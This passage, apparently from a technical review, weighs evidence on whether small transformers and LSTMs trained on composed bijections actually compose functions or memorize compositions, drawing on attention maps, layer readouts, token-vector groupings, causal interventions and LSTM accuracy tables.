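With 21 functions and 10 symbols there are 210 function-symbol pairs, so this construction needs 210 hidden units. If the identity has a separate task token for each of the five slots, the number rises to 250. Neither number is a proven minimum for all networks.

Trained networks needed about 500 hidden units. Ramesh and colleagues conjecture that the extra units make training easier. But their networks always have four hidden units for each unit of width, so a network with 500 hidden units also has a width of about 125. The narrower networks may have failed because their vectors were too short, not because they had too few hidden units. Varying the number of hidden units at a fixed width would distinguish between these explanations.

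The real task is also harder than the one in the proof. The network generates the first symbol of a new string from the position of the previous string's last symbol. The symbol it needs is five positions earlier, so attention must fetch both that symbol and the task token. The MLP must then ignore the symbol already at the current position.

### Attention maps

Attention in a 12-layer network is hard to interpret, so Ramesh and colleagues examined a one-layer network trained on 50 random in-order compositions. They kept the list of functions fixed and averaged the attention weights over 1,000 strings. For each symbol of a result, the weight was concentrated on the task token for the current step and the symbol the function applies to. The pattern was the same for other lists of functions. *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, the first version of the study, named these two tokens only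 as speculation.

A large attention weight does not prove that the network uses the information at that position. But in a one-layer network, attention is the only route between positions, so a task token with almost no weight can hardly affect the result. A network that had memorized whole lists would need several task tokens to distinguish the lists. If the attention map is accurate, this network can use only one task token at each step, so it must treat that step the same way in trained and held-out lists.

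This argument does not apply to deeper networks, where information from one task token can reach the current position through other positions. Even in one layer, individual cases can differ from the average, and a small attention weight can have a large effect if the vector it multiplies is long.

The map also does not show whether the network finds the task token by its position or by its type, because both methods select the same token in an in-order list. A map for a list with displaced functions would distinguish them.

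A similar comparison could help explain why training on the base functions fails. A one-layer network that has the attention pattern described above and all 20 tables should be able to compose any in-order list. If a network trained on the base functions spreads its attention differently, the problem is probably in how it selects the task token or the string.

### Reading out the answer after each layer

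To find where deeper networks look up the answer, Ramesh and colleagues took the vectors after each attention stage and each MLP and passed them straight to the network's output layer. They call this a linear probe, though it needs no extra training. They measured how often the predicted token was correct, using 1,000 strings and 200 compositions.

In a 12-layer network trained on 100 random compositions, accuracy rose sharply after the MLPs in the last few layers. In a one-layer network, it rose only after the MLP, not after attention. Across the 15 depths tested, from 1 to 60 layers, accuracy mostly rose in the second half of the network, and more gradually in deeper networks. The researchers suspect that deep networks spread the functions over several layers.

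The caption of the figure for these 15 networks attributes the sharp rise to attention, but the accompanying text attributes it to the MLPs. The text is probably right, because it agrees with the separate results for 12 layers and because attention alone cannot perform the lookup if it only adds a symbol's vector to a function's. The caption may be left over from an earlier interpretation, since the abstract of the paper's earlier version, *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, emphasizes the attention layers in the second half of the network. However, the text of that version also reports the rise after the MLPs.

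For the same reason, the readout is weak evidence of composition. A one-layer network that had memorized its training lists would also need its MLP to combine the tokens, so the readout's accuracy would probably rise at the same point. Applying the readout to a direct-format model known to memorize compositions would be a useful control.

A readout can also miss an answer that an earlier layer holds. The output layer can decode an answer only in the form the last layer normally produces, and the earlier layer may represent it differently. A separately trained probe might find the answer, but a powerful probe could learn to do the lookup itself.

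### Groups of token vectors

Ramesh and colleagues also computed the inner product of every pair of learned token vectors. The inner product is zero when two vectors are at right angles. As in the construction, the vectors for task tokens were at right angles to those for data symbols. But functions from the same slot had similar vectors, whereas the construction gives each function its own direction. The pattern was much the same in networks of different sizes.

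These groups may have little to do with composition. The training loss covers the prompt as well as the answer, so the network also learns to predict the next task token. After the third slot, the only possible tokens are the four functions of the fourth slot and the identity. The network uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so functions that are likely in the same slot may get similar vectors. This would fit the finding that the groups appear only when training is limited to in-order lists.

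A network that memorized every list would learn to predict the prompt in the same way, so it might well show the same groups. An experimenter could test this explanation by leaving the prompt out of the loss and seeing whether the groups disappear.

### Testing the explanation by changing the network

Attention maps, readouts and token vectors all come from observing the network without changing it, so they can fit the proposed procedure even if the network gets its answers in another way. A stronger test is to change one component and check whether the output changes as it should under that procedure.

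For the bijections, an experimenter could run two prompts with different functions in the fourth slot, say g in the first and h in the second. At step four, the experimenter would replace what attention takes from the task tokens in the first run with what it takes from them in the second. If the network composes, the first run should then write the result of h for its own string. The two prompts should also have different strings and different functions in the other slots. Otherwise the change may recreate the second run, which would happen in a memorizing network too.

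Ramesh and colleagues describe their attention results as preliminary and report no test of this kind. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) reports such tests on another task. Each prompt defines symbols as colours, such as "A = red" and "D = pink", and shows a function through an example. In "A S D = pink red", the function S swaps the two colours. The model must then apply the function to a new combination of symbols.

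Their transformer has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each has two layers, with eight attention heads per layer. After training on 10,000 prompts, the model answered 98 percent of 2,000 held-out prompts correctly.

Working backwards from the output, Tang and colleagues found one decoder head that usually attends to the colour the model is about to write. For the first three colours of the answer, it did so more than 90 percent of the time. They then replaced the output of every encoder head except one with its average, and measured how much of the correct attention remained.

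That led them to a chain of two encoder heads. The first marks each symbol in the definitions with its position in the question, and the second passes this mark on to the symbol's colour. When they disabled the first head and another with a similar function, the position information disappeared from the second head's output. Disabling the second head and its counterpart disrupted the information further on. Editing the network's internal vectors also changed its answers in predictable ways.

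This is much better evidence than an attention map alone, but it supports a different procedure. The prompt defines the functions, so the network does not have to store random tables in its weights. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an MLP looks up bijections as the construction does.

Disabling only one head may have little effect if another performs the same function, so similar heads need to be disabled together. A small model of bijections can avoid this problem. The number of heads made no difference to accuracy in the one-layer networks of Ramesh and colleagues, so an experimenter could run the test on a network with a single head.

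Direct-format models need a different test because they never write the intermediate result. The closest example is the additive-function experiment that blocked the second task token.

### What different architectures can learn

If the proposed procedure is right, a network needs a way to fetch the current task token and enough capacity to store the tables, but not many layers. This mostly fits the results of Ramesh and colleagues, who compared network sizes and found that one layer was enough and that very deep networks, with up to 60 layers, did worse.

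The reported averages include the trained compositions, so they do not show whether the deep networks memorized those compositions or failed to learn them too.

The LSTMs provide a clearer contrast because the table reports their accuracy on trained and held-out compositions separately. Each cell gives the two scores in that order, after training on 50 random compositions in the step-by-step format.

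| Layers | 120 hidden units | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% / 9.3% | 36.2% / 10.3% | 99.9% / 20.1% | 99.9% / 22.9% |
| 2 | 60.3% / 12.4% | 99.3% / 21.3% | 99.9% / 25.3% | 99.8% / 28.8% |
| 4 | 18.7% / 6.6% | 100.0% / 13.9% | 100.0% / 17.6% | 9.9% / 10.0% |

The LSTMs are not limited by their size, since even a one-layer LSTM with 1,024 hidden units has more than four million weights, compared with about 170,000 in a single transformer layer of the usual width.

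The meaning of the best held-out score, 28.8 percent, depends on the type of generation. In guided generation, a network that had learned little more than copying would score 28 percent if it copied correctly whenever the last slot held the identity and guessed otherwise. In free generation, the same score would require about 76 percent accuracy at each step, if mistakes were spread evenly, so the network would have learned much of each table.

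In a later test, Ramesh and colleagues placed each task token directly after the string to which it applies, so the LSTM no longer had to remember it for long. After training on 100 compositions, seven of the nine networks with at least 256 hidden units averaged between 85 and 89 percent over all in-order compositions. Training on more compositions may account for part of the gain, but LSTMs can evidently compose bijections fairly well when the right task token is nearby. This supports the idea that attention helps transformers mainly by retrieving that token, and the first LSTM results therefore do not show that LSTMs are generally unable to compose.

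### Comparing intermediate and final answers

The step-by-step format also allows a check that requires only the model's output. Because the functions are bijections, a wrong intermediate result leads to a wrong final answer unless a second mistake cancels the first. A model that gives the right answer after a wrong intermediate result has therefore probably taken a shortcut.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that equivalent compositions encourage shortcuts even when training includes every intermediate result. They base this on cases in string operations where the model got the steps wrong but the answer right.

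But some of these cases may be harmless mistakes. Take "sort, then mode" on the string "h d f". The correct intermediate result is "d f h", and the final answer is "d", because all the letters are equally frequent and ties go to the first in the alphabet. A model that skipped the sort would write "h d f", apply mode correctly, and still get "d". It would have made a sorting error, but not taken a shortcut past the written steps. Telling the two apart requires checking whether each result follows from the string the model wrote just before it.

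With bijections, the models of Pruthi and colleagues were as accurate on full sequences of results as on final answers. This match is hardly informative at the trained number of active functions, where accuracy was near 100 percent and there were almost no wrong steps to examine. It is better evidence at other numbers of active functions, where the models made many mistakes but never reached a right answer through a wrong step. The two accuracies would also match if a model had memorized every intermediate result of a trained list, so the check detects only one kind of shortcut and has to be run on held-out lists.

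In a more demanding version of the check, the experimenter changes an intermediate result while the model is writing. For instance, after the model writes "2 0 1", the experimenter replaces it with "3 0 1" and lets the model continue. If the model composes, the next result should be the next function applied to "3 0 1". If it works from the original string or has memorized the results for the list, it may continue as though nothing had changed. If it does neither, the mismatch with the earlier strings may have disrupted its output, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success.

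### Signs of composing and memorizing

| Sign | What it suggests | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on held-out lists with no equivalent in training | Composing | Strong evidence of generalization, but not of a particular procedure |
| Right answers on trained lists with new strings, near chance on held-out lists | Memorizing compositions | Strong, if training shows every function in the slots where the test uses it |
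| Right final answer after a wrong intermediate result | A shortcut | Strong for bijections; for functions that lose information, only if the later results do not follow from the wrong one |
| Equal accuracy on final answers and full sequences | No shortcut past the written steps | Weak when both are near 100 percent, and compatible with memorized steps |
| Later results follow a string that the experimenter altered | Composing | Strong on held-out lists, but so far only a proposal for these models |
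| Attention only to the current task token and symbol | Composing | Fairly strong with one layer, weak with many |
| Answer readable only after an MLP | The MLP does the lookup | Weak as a sign of composing, since a memorizing network may look the same |
| Token vectors grouped by slot | Training on in-order lists | Very weak, since predicting the prompt may produce the groups |
| Weight matrices that use few directions | Composing | Weak, since Ali's best models had intermediate values |
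| Replacing one task token's contribution changes that step as predicted | Composing | The strongest sign if it holds on held-out lists, but so far only a proposal for bijections |
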